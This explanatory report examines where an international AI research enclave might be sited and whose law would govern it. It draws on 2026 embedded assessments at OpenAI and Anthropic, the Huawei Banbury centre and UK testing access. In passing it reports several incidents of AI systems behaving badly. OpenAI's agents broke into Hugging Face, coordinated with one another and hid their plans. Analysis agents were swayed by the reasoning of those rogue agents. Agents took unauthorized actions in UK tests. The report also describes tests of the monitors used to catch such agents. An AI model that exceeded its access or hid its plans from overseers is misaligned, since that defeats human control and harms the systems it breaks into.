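# Where to Put an International AI Research Enclave, and Whose Law Applies There

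## What is an international AI research enclave, and what does its location decide?

An international AI research enclave is a guarded facility where researchers from several countries study the internals of a company's closed or unreleased AI model, and from which nobody can remove the model. The company that built the model (the developer) still owns it. An international institution with its own staff and visiting scientists (the research body) studies it. The facility is on the territory of a host state, which need not be the developer's home state, the country where the company is incorporated. Although "enclave" usually means a patch of one country inside another, a research enclave remains part of the host state's territory. Its location determines who may enter without permission, and strongly affects who holds the records and who can punish a theft.

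### Why anyone would build such a room

A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that combine with a user's text to produce a reply. Most outsiders see only the reply. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published by the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute, sorts outside access into levels. It is based mainly on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. With black-box access, a tester can question the model and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model gave to each candidate word, and sometimes permission to retrain the model on new data. White-box access covers everything: the weights, the intermediate values the model computes on its way to an answer, the training data and the developer's documentation.

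The argument for white-box access starts from the limits of black-box testing. Testers can try only so many questions, and their guesses about where the problems are shape what they ask and therefore what they find. Stephen Casper and others, whose work Hurel and colleagues draw on, add that explanations based only on outputs can get cause and effect wrong, because the tester does not know the model's design. These limits matter most when testing whether a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. Such a model might answer every test question acceptably, leaving its internal values as the only other evidence.

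Plenty of useful work needs no such access. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) observed in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that researchers can develop evaluations and deliberately provoke bad behaviour through an ordinary remote connection. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the parts of a network do, requires the weights and the architecture, but in their view perhaps not those of the latest models. This limits the case for an enclave. Where an older model will do, a developer can lend one whose theft would do it little harm. But studying an older model won't show whether a particular new system is safe to release, which a worried government would probably ask first.

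Developers risk losing both a model's weights and the know-how used to build it. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model and retrain it to remove its safeguards. A competitor who learns about the architecture, training data and training methods could build something similar. Hurel and colleagues call these risks "model theft" and "capability reconstruction", and rate each form of access for both. Reading a model's internals scores high for theft, and seeing its training data scores high for reconstruction. They call the ratings indicative, and Google supported the project, so the scores are best read as an informed summary of what worries people in the field.

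This worry has precedents. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. In 2025 US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with economic espionage over information about the company's AI supercomputing centres. The LLaMA case is the closer precedent, since Meta had sent the weights to researchers who had permission to receive them.

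In an enclave, the weights stay where they are and the researchers travel to them. A visitor passes a security screening, leaves her phone in a locker and sits down at a terminal on a network with no outside connection. She can run experiments on the model and view or alter its internal values, but she cannot save files to anything she can carry. The system records her session, and a reviewer checks her notes and charts before they leave the building. Hurel and colleagues list most of these measures (no-export environments, session logging and personnel screening). They also list hardware enclaves, which are protected areas inside a processor that keep data unreadable even to the machine's operator. A research enclave might contain thousands of these components.

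These measures protect files better than know-how. A scientist who has learned how a company trains its models takes that knowledge with her when she leaves, and no search will find it. The safeguards against this are mostly limits on what each person may see and contract clauses that forbid her to use what she learned. Such a clause protects the company only if a court will enforce it, so it matters which court would hear a breach and whether anyone could bring her before it. An international enclave faces a further difficulty because it would admit people paid by foreign governments. Hurel and colleagues studied only independent evaluators, not government regulators, and state-sponsored actors come first on their list of likely model thieves.

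### Three addresses

The enclave could be a locked floor in the developer's offices, say in San Francisco. A researcher from Seoul would wear a company visitor's badge, use a terminal that company engineers maintain, and pass a company guard on the way out. This arrangement is closest to the embedded assessments that AI companies began in 2026, in which outsiders work inside the developer's offices and systems.

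The enclave could also be inside the fence of a national laboratory. The developer would deliver a copy of the model's weights on sealed machines, soldiers or ministry guards would check a researcher's passport, and the host state's security service would already have had a say in whether to admit her.

The enclave could also be a building in Geneva run by an international organization, a body that states have created by treaty. If city police arrived with a warrant, they could not enter without the organization's consent, because the host-state agreement, the treaty between the organization and the host state, makes the premises inviolable. The organization will usually also have immunity from legal process, which protects it from being sued or prosecuted in national courts.

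Debates about these sites often involve several questions at once, because "location" covers matters that can be decided separately. The table shows the arrangement one would expect at each site if nobody negotiated anything unusual.

| | Developer's premises | Government site | International organization's premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the building? | The developer or its landlord | The host state | The organization, or the host state as its landlord |
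| Who owns the machines? | The developer or its cloud provider | The host state or the developer | The organization or the developer |
| Who owns the weights? | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Who keeps the logs? | The developer | The host state | The organization |
| Who employs the researchers? | The research body or their home universities | The same, or the host state | The organization, with visitors from elsewhere |
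| Whose police may enter? | The host state's, with a warrant | The host state's, which controls the gate anyway | The host state's, only with consent |

Contracts can change nearly every row. A developer could rent a room to the research body and let it keep its own logs. A government could house machines it has promised not to touch. A developer can keep ownership of its weights at any of the three sites, even if it sends a copy to Geneva. Private parties cannot change the last row by contract, because only a state can agree to keep its own police out.

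The logs show what each researcher looked at, so an investigator would want them first after a leak. They also show what the researchers were beginning to suspect about the model, which the research body may not want the developer to see.

### Three powers inside one word

Jurisdiction is a state's power over conduct. Lawyers divide it into the power to make law, the power to try cases and the power to enforce law on the spot. A state often has one of these powers without the others, so knowing whose police may enter the enclave answers only part of the legal question.

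A state can make laws that apply far beyond its borders. The United States, for example, taxes its citizens even when they live and work in Lisbon. A state's courts can also try cases governed by another state's law. If a driver from Lyon knocks down a cyclist in Madrid, the cyclist can sue him in Lyon, and the French judge will normally apply Spanish law. A state's power to enforce its laws is narrower. A Detroit police officer who sees a wanted man across the river in Windsor may not cross into Canada and arrest him, even with a valid warrant.

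A developer working in an enclave abroad is still subject to its home state's law. The home state can forbid the company to share certain technology with certain foreigners, and can punish it at its headquarters if it does. But the home state loses the ability to send officers into the enclave. The host state can send its own officers in unless it has signed an agreement giving up that power.

### What earlier proposals say about the site

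Plans for a shared international AI laboratory predate the idea of a guarded room for company models. In March 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that the United States found a multilateral research institute with its allies, and in May 2022 a Stanford group published a blueprint for it. *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*, by Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues, places the institute at an established university in the United States, with a laboratory on site. The institute would rest on an instrument of American law, a cooperative agreement with the National Science Foundation, the US agency that funds basic research, while the member governments negotiated a founding agreement on governance, values and research security. The plan was for like-minded democracies, and it would be hard to persuade other countries to accept it.

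The AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues described in 2023 is the closest forerunner of the enclave, because it would study AI models obtained through agreements with leading developers rather than build its own. It would bring together experts to work on making these models reliable and harder to misuse. The proposal was based on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, the international fusion reactor project. Several of its authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which lends weight to their doubt that developers would grant enough access. To address developers' fears, they suggest restricted membership, separate compartments for information and internal review. They name no site or legal form, but they note that the project, unlike CERN and ITER, need not be intergovernmental, so it could draw on companies and civil society. A body not created by treaty would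 have to persuade its host to grant, as a special favour, the protections that treaty organizations receive almost automatically.

The most detailed discussion of location comes from a more radical plan. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a single facility with a worldwide monopoly on training the most powerful models, under a treaty that would ban such work everywhere else. They wanted it in a geopolitically neutral and secure country and offered Singapore as an example, citing its technical expertise, stability and good relations with both Washington and Beijing. The facility would have biometric locks, isolated networks, compartmentalized teams and monitoring of scientists' private lives. Staff would sign non-disclosure agreements, with penalties up to imprisonment for breaking them.

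But an international organization has no prisons, so some state must make the disclosure a crime, arrest the scientist and try her. The plan does not identify that state or mention a host-state agreement or immunities, though immunities for staff would directly affect whether Singapore could prosecute.

Later papers mostly pursue other aims. Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, argued that an international research entity is more likely than regulation to detect AI risks. In the same month Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketched an inspection agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and, separately, a US-led partnership of allies that would train frontier models at heavily secured facilities. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, urged the United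 States and China to jointly back one laboratory. Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025), in *A Joint International AI Lab*, used laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens as their precedent and considered how to keep proprietary research details from leaking.

One of these later plans treats where computers are and who owns them as separate aspects of location. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that mid-sized powers pool their resources to build their own frontier models. It advises such a partnership to rely as little as possible on computers that are in non-member states or owned by foreign entities. If Germany were a member, a data centre there could still be foreign-owned.

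Abecassis and colleagues, like the MAGIC plan, describe a body that trains the models itself. Its member states must trust one another, but they do not ask a private company to open up a model it built and owns. Belfield's partnership does include companies, as partners in the training. An enclave for closed models needs a company to let outsiders study its most valuable property, which raises questions of theft, compensation and trade secrets that states training their own models can largely avoid.

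### Whether one exists

A search of sources up to early December 2026 found no international enclave of this kind, either operating or under negotiation. This doesn't prove that none exists, since governments can discuss such projects privately for a long time.

A surprise would most likely come from the talks between the United States and China. The White House announced in September that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported in November that Scott Bessent described a modest agenda of preventing misunderstandings, sharing best practices for testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and opening a direct channel for serious incidents. Two governments can compare testing methods without showing each other their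 models. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in China that month, Bessent said the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement from the talks included the agreement, and reports no joint facility. It also quotes Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, which suggests little appetite for a treaty organization.

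Among friendlier governments, an enclave would most obviously develop from the international network of national AI safety and security institutes. Some members already test company models. Hurel and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and that its US counterpart has voluntary testing agreements with developers. But these institutes work for their own governments, and the sources consulted describe no shared building or common legal personality. As of May 2026, there was no agreed international standard for giving outsiders access. China's place is also unsettled. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, a think-tank paper on running the network, warns that the United States and its allies might be reluctant to include the Chinese government, despite China's importance in frontier AI.

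## What happens when the enclave is on the developer's premises?

The developer and the research body can set up an enclave in the developer's own building by contract, without a treaty. The developer provides a room for the researchers, and the weights stay on its machines, behind the defences that already protect them, so it need not trust anyone else to guard a second copy. The two parties can agree on such a contract in weeks, while a host-state agreement needs a government's signature and often a parliament's consent.

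The two sides then have to settle by contract what treaties and statutes would settle elsewhere, including who may enter, which files visitors may open, who keeps their notes, what they may publish, and which court or arbitrator hears disputes. The contract binds only those who sign it, so a consular officer still decides whether a foreign researcher gets a visa, and the police can still arrive with a warrant.

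If the building is in San Francisco and the developer is American, the host state and the home state are both the United States, so one government makes the law, runs the courts and commands the police. This arrangement suits the developer, whose lawyers know those courts and who can call on the police to stop a thief before he leaves the country. It is much less attractive to a foreign science ministry, because the researchers it sends have roughly the legal protection of tourists.

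The developer's day-to-day power comes from owning the building, the machines and the logs. In common-law countries an owner can generally withdraw a visitor's permission to be on the premises, even if doing so breaks a contract. The visitor can sue for money, but judges seldom order a company to keep letting someone in. The company's engineers also decide which version of the model a terminal loads, and they can read the logs. A research body can bargain for safeguards on each point, such as a room run by its own staff, like the laboratories nuclear inspectors have inside some reprocessing plants, but it must negotiate with the company whose permission it needs to return.

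### What companies allowed in 2026

Outside testers have mostly worked remotely. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, was still doing so in June 2026, when it evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had access to the finished model and a "railfree" version, and could read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. METR (2026) disclosed that it had signed a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post, so OpenAI had a say over what METR published even though the testers worked off-site.

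The fullest study of embedded assessments is *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), led by GovAI, an AI governance research group. Charnock and colleagues mainly argue that many risks now depend on how a company uses its own models internally, for instance whether its software would notice an AI agent misbehaving. A tester who only queries a copy of the model from outside cannot find that out. They also expect on-site work to be safer for the company, because it can impose physical controls that it could not impose on a tester at home. The drawback is that visitors come across sensitive information by accident. To limit this, Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting visitors, supervising them, keeping them physically apart from unrelated work, and restricting what they take offsite.

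METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026, at Anthropic. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. Charnock and colleagues take this as proof that the arrangement is feasible and useful. It is fair evidence of both, although the test was small.

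The second took place at OpenAI after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a hub for open-source AI. Two METR employees and one researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they initially had two days on site, and OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. OpenAI set the terms and confined the inquiry to the week of the attack, as The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reported, though the agents had been hacking through other systems for two months. The researchers could not question the model involved and had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data.

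Those limits affected the quality of the work. The team had far more records than three people could read, so it handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the agents' output was often missing key details, wrong or overconfident. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told The Indian Express that the analysis agents were often swayed by the reasoning of the rogue agents they were studying. METR's report still ran to 91 pages and revealed how the rogue agents had coordinated and tried to hide their plans. OpenAI's own 38-page account covered the full two months in less depth.

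METR and Redwood ran a separate pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to examine its system for monitoring agents, but announced it only in October. Each sent one researcher, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI gave them what the two groups called "a deep level of access" to internal code and documents, and to some technical staff.

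On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, a company that builds tools for examining the inside of neural networks.

| Engagement | People and time | Subject | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March | One person, three weeks | Monitoring of internal agents | Covered only a subset of the monitors |
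| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August | Three people, six days | The Hugging Face incident | One week of events |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, 21 July to 11 August | Two people, three weeks | Monitoring of internal agents | Only a broad summary for the public |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from early December | Six weeks | OpenAI's own alignment tests | No publication on internal-only models |
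| Apollo at OpenAI, announced 16 November | Six people, four months | Whether models subvert their developer's controls | OpenAI authorizes staff contacts |
| METR at OpenAI, announced 16 November | Not announced | OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and its monitoring | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Goodfire at OpenAI, announced 16 November | Not announced | Model internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

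Goodfire's task is the closest to what an enclave is for, since its researchers will study the model's internal values, but on paper it is the least independent of the four. OpenAI's announcement, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length, makes OpenAI's own researchers the primary audience, with Goodfire publishing what it learns along the way. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. The arrangement may well make models safer, but a foreign government could not use it to check a company's claims.

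### The rules inside the building

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for the on-site environment, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors' announcements give more detail on how some of these work.

OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee before the embedded assessment pilot starts, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It also provides the workspace, devices and infrastructure and pays for the computing, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce takes no fee. In the summer pilot, OpenAI's devices never left the premises, and someone accompanied both researchers on site. These conditions are ordinary for a private nonprofit. A research body whose members include rival governments would find the approval clause much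 harder to accept, because a company could use it to exclude one country's scientists without giving a political reason.

The protocols also provide for cool-off periods. Charnock and colleagues list these among the ways to protect trade secrets, and The Straits Times notes that AI companies fear evaluators will carry proprietary information to rivals. California law voids most contracts that stop a person from practising a lawful profession, so if the enclave is in California, local courts might not enforce a clause that keeps a former assessor from joining a competitor.

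Transluce's staff will have access to a set list of material: a handful of models (including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally), raw chains of thought, selected alignment tests, many transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can request more during their work, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce may report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo's agreement covers specified claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has promised not to hide data merely because it is unfavourable. Outsiders could hardly check whether OpenAI keeps that promise, because only the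 people who decided to withhold the data can see it.

Apollo may speak with employees whom OpenAI has authorized, and may suggest others. If an unauthorized employee approaches an assessor, the assessor must tell OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported. Apollo also cannot publish what an employee says without either attestation, which is OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent evidence. For example, if an engineer says that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo cannot publish that on her word alone. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

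There is a reasonable case for requiring employees to speak through an approved channel, because an engineer can misremember and a company should not have to answer in public for every casual remark. But a frightened employee is the person least likely to use such a channel, and the rule protects the company far more than it protects her.

Publication terms have improved for assessors, though unevenly. In June OpenAI had to approve METR's whole post. In the summer pilot OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish a broad summary and could not disclose where OpenAI had made redactions. Under the November agreements Transluce and Apollo write their own reports. OpenAI may ask them to redact confidential information, which can include the evidence behind a conclusion. Both may say publicly how the redactions affected what they could show. Apollo Research's *A Pilot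 Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and describes them as essential to the pilot.

The restriction that would matter most to an enclave is that Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its public findings will therefore concern released models, though the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete version. Governments would want an enclave largely to study models that nobody outside the company has seen. Under the same restriction, its researchers could spend a year studying such a model and be allowed to report their results only to the company's own overseers.

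Transluce's disputes with OpenAI stay inside the company's structure. Transluce first takes a disagreement over access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, and can then go to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but it is part of the foundation that controls OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues would send the most serious unresolved concerns to a government body. An international research body would probably want an arbitrator whom neither side appoints alone.

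### "Employee-like access"

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged on 12 September to match the commitment and give evaluators employee-like access. Six days later more than a hundred researchers and heads of organizations set out conditions for this in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that evaluators come from several organizations with different expertise, have full editorial control, be protected from retaliation, and get the same level of access as highly privileged employees doing comparable work. They also asked for openness about methods and terms. They would allow redaction only for a limited time and only for critical interests such as security or privacy, though developers could also withhold their customers' sensitive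 data.

The November agreements meet some of these conditions. OpenAI chose several organizations, and Transluce keeps editorial control and takes no fee. The agreements fall short on access. Transluce itself says its access will be "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors' scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack. She said employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI had also fired three employees who worked on safety, who later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise".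 Mother Jones objected that OpenAI could set different terms for each assessor, with very different amounts of time and access. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the parties have published the terms it criticizes.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. A spokesperson added that assessors can ask to speak with people who are not on the list, and that there is a process for getting company statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI also presented the programme as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord on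 Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government.

The reply is true but incomplete. The Forum's conditions are what evaluators and academics want, and no industry body has adopted them. But Altman promised a kind of access, and a company can compare the access it gives assessors with the access it gives its own staff without waiting for a standard. I think Mowshowitz is right that OpenAI acted voluntarily and chose credible partners, but that the agreements do not fulfil the pledge.

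Some of the criticisms matter less for an enclave. A scientist who studies a model's internal values can do without Slack, but she needs the right to run experiments that the company did not foresee. Whether she has it depends on who must justify a refusal. Charnock and colleagues would give evaluators whatever they ask for unless the developer has, and shares, a specific reason to refuse. Under Transluce's terms, OpenAI simply decides. That rule hinders research more than auditing, because a researcher often cannot say in advance what she will need. Apollo's pilot may already show the effect. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Nightingale's researchers think the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. The outlet is minor, and the pilot has months to run.

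A contract cannot easily remove the developer's power over the next contract. Transluce expects to do a broader assessment in early 2027, but its terms are still under negotiation and will be while Transluce's staff write their first report. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that this standard cannot deal with the use of future access to influence current findings, and that its check on employment misses pending job offers. He identifies an incentive without showing that any evaluator has given in to it, and METR and Redwood did publish findings that embarrassed OpenAI. Still, it is hard to detect when an assessor goes easy on a company. An enclave with a ten-year lease would be less exposed to this pressure than a six-week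 pilot.

### Why a court can demand the notes

Confidentiality clauses bind only the people who sign them, so they don't stop a judge from ordering disclosure. The clearest American example of this risk is the Capital One data breach. In 2019 an intruder copied the bank's personal data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. The bank's outside lawyers hired Mandiant, a security company, to investigate and report to them. Customers sued and asked for the report. Capital One refused, relying on the work-product doctrine, which usually lets a party withhold documents it prepared because of litigation.

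In May 2020 a federal magistrate judge in Virginia, John Anderson, ordered Capital One to hand over the report, and a district judge upheld the order the next month. Anderson concluded that the bank would have commissioned a substantially similar report even if nobody had been about to sue. It already had a contract with Mandiant for this kind of work, and the lawyers' agreement called for the same services. Capital One had paid the original retainer from a budget it labelled business-critical, not legal. It had also shared the report with about fifty employees, four regulators and its accountant.

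An embedded assessment would be even harder to shield in this way, since its purpose is safety and often publication. The ruling concerned documents held by a party to the lawsuit, but American courts can also order outsiders to produce records by subpoena. A non-disclosure agreement does not override a subpoena, but it usually obliges the assessor to warn the developer, which can then ask the judge to narrow the subpoena, keep the documents under seal or, where trade secrets are at stake, cancel the subpoena. Judges often limit who may see such material but rarely treat it as wholly beyond reach.

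This is a practical worry for OpenAI's assessors. California has sued the company, and the state's attorney general has described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. The people who investigated the incident have records that the state's lawyers might want. Apollo's attestation rule does not help either, because it only governs what Apollo may publish. Notes of what the engineer said about the monitor could still end up in court after OpenAI had declined to confirm her account.

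Charnock and colleagues say developers may fear that assessments will uncover improprieties with legal consequences, and they recommend agreeing in advance how to handle legally compelled disclosure. Such a procedure gives the developer time to object, but the judge still decides. The parties can also keep fewer records, but then the researchers cannot show how they reached a conclusion, and nobody can work out how a leak happened.

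Foreign members of a research body would face the same orders. If the enclave is in San Francisco, a Korean institute's scientist may have her notes about an American company's model used as evidence in an American lawsuit unconnected to her institute.

### Huawei's evaluation centre in Banbury

The embedded assessments of 2026 are too recent to show what happens to such an arrangement over a decade. Britain has a longer record with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. British phone and broadband networks had come to rely on Huawei's products, and the government wanted people it trusted to examine them. In 2010 the company opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei owned and funded the centre, where British staff with high-level security clearance examined the products' source code.

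In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government let Huawei keep the centre but added an oversight board in 2014. A senior official from the signals intelligence agency GCHQ chaired the board, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and other members came from government departments and telecoms operators. Auditors checked each year whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the centre's work.

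The board's annual reports became steadily harsher, which counts against the idea that a company's ownership must corrupt the findings. In 2018 the board said for the first time that it could offer only limited assurance about the risks to national security. In its 2019 report, it said inspectors had found 70 complete copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in the software of one mobile base station. A well-run project would normally keep one up-to-date copy, since each old copy could carry known flaws. The board also reported no material progress on the problems it had raised a year earlier. British officials blamed poor engineering and said they did not believe the Chinese state had caused the defects.

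For years the inspectors also could not confirm that the source code they read in Banbury matched the software running in British networks. Huawei's build process, which turns source code into machine instructions, was so untidy that the inspectors could not reliably reproduce the company's finished software from the source.

The same problem would arise in an AI enclave. Researchers could spend months studying a model while the company served customers with a later one. Researchers could partly address this by comparing hashes, short strings calculated from a file that change if even one of the model's weights changes. If the hash of the model in the enclave matched that of the model in use, the two would be the same. But to calculate the second hash themselves, researchers would need access to the company's live servers, which are outside the enclave. If the company's engineers calculated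 it instead, the researchers would again have to trust the company.

The government behind Banbury's oversight board could shut Huawei out of the British market, so the company had a strong reason to tolerate bad reports and promise repairs, though the repairs still came slowly. AI assessors in 2026, such as METR and Transluce, lack that backing. They can publish a finding, or complain that OpenAI has blocked one, but they cannot stop a model's release. A research body would be in the same position unless its member states agreed to act on its findings.

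The British centre also did not have to deal with mixed nationalities, because one government cleared the staff and took responsibility for them. An enclave with researchers from ten countries would have no common clearance, so the developer would have to accept ten vetting systems or insist on its own.

A US decision eventually overtook the centre's work. In May 2020 the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that by then led the oversight board, judged that it could no longer be confident of assuring the security of future Huawei equipment built with substitute parts. In July the government told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of that year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. A developer that hosts an enclave in a foreign office would be similarly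 exposed to the export rules of a state that was not party to the contract.

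## What happens when the enclave is on a host state's government site?

On a government site the host state owns the building as well as supervising it, whereas in Banbury the British government supervised a building that Huawei owned. The developer has to bring its model to the state. The site could be a national laboratory or the offices of a national AI institute, such as those that Britain and the United States launched in November 2023. The developer gains protection that a company cannot buy, but it and the research body must accept the state's decisions about who enters and what leaves.

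### What the state adds

A company can check a job applicant's references and criminal record, but a state's counter-intelligence service can also find out whether the applicant has been meeting a foreign spy. It may already know that someone is trying to recruit staff at the site as spies. This matters for an enclave because governments are among those most likely to try to steal a leading model.

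Many government sites also have rooms that security officials have approved for secret material, such as the American sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF. Officials inspect a SCIF's walls, doors, alarms and soundproofing before anyone uses it. An enclave in such a room would start with a working set of rules, which the developer and the research body would otherwise have to write themselves. But state ownership does not guarantee containment. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported that AI agents took unauthorized actions during the UK institute's own cyber tests in July 2026.

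Stricter criminal law can also apply on a government site. Britain's National Security Act 2023 lets courts imprison someone for up to 14 years for entering, approaching or photographing a "prohibited place" for a purpose they know, or ought to know, is prejudicial to the country's safety or interests. Unauthorized entry can bring up to six months in prison, even if the intruder meant no harm. Military land and the intelligence agencies' buildings qualify automatically. An AI laboratory run by a civilian ministry probably would not, but a minister can add a site by regulations.

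The Act's trade-secret offence applies wherever the secret is kept, so it would also protect the developer in an ordinary London office. A person commits the offence by copying, keeping or disclosing a trade secret without authority, if she should have known she lacked authority and acted for a foreign power or meant to benefit one. The maximum sentence is again 14 years. Weights easily meet the definition of a trade secret because they are valuable and their owner guards them. The offence is useful because English courts do not treat information as property that can be stolen. In *Oxford v Moss* (1978), the court held that a student who obtained an exam paper in advance had not stolen the information in it.

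This offence might alarm visiting scientists. Suppose a researcher from a ministry laboratory in Brasília tells her director how the developer trained its model, although the enclave's rules forbid it. She may have committed the offence because her employer is part of a foreign government, whereas a thief who sold the same information to a private rival would not have. The developer, as owner of the secret, would largely decide what counted as authorized.

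### Getting a model through the gate

None of this helps if the developer keeps its model off the site. Britain's AI Security Institute is a directorate of the government's science and technology department, and ministers set it up without legislation. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) gave the institute a "failing" grade for its power to correct companies, because it cannot make them disclose anything, change a model or delay a release. The grade is one analyst's judgment, but the institute's lack of legal power is not in dispute.

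Relying on goodwill worked well for the institute for almost three years. But on 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving it to the institute first. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* (2026), this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had given no organization outside the United States access. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release.

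Later that month the White House asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that Politico broke the story and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior American official who said the reason was "because they're American companies" and described this as the policy for every new frontier model.

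The institute regained access after 17 days (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he added that a country relying on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

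So the institute needed the goodwill of both the developer and its home state. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that Britain could act as an honest broker on AI safety because it isn't one of the two AI superpowers, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham has made a similar pitch. Much the same argument could apply to any middle-sized country hosting an enclave. But a host that builds no leading models must get them from countries that do, and one of those countries cut off the supply for 17 days by making a request.

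If the host only has remote access to the model, the developer can cut off that access in a minute. Once the developer has delivered the weights to a British laboratory, the US government can block delivery of the next model but needs British cooperation to recover the last one. A research body would therefore want a copy on site, and the developer and its home state have the same reason to refuse.

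Narayan has declined to rule out a law on testing. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model there, much as it could bar Huawei from its networks. That condition would give it little power over a model that a company uses only internally.

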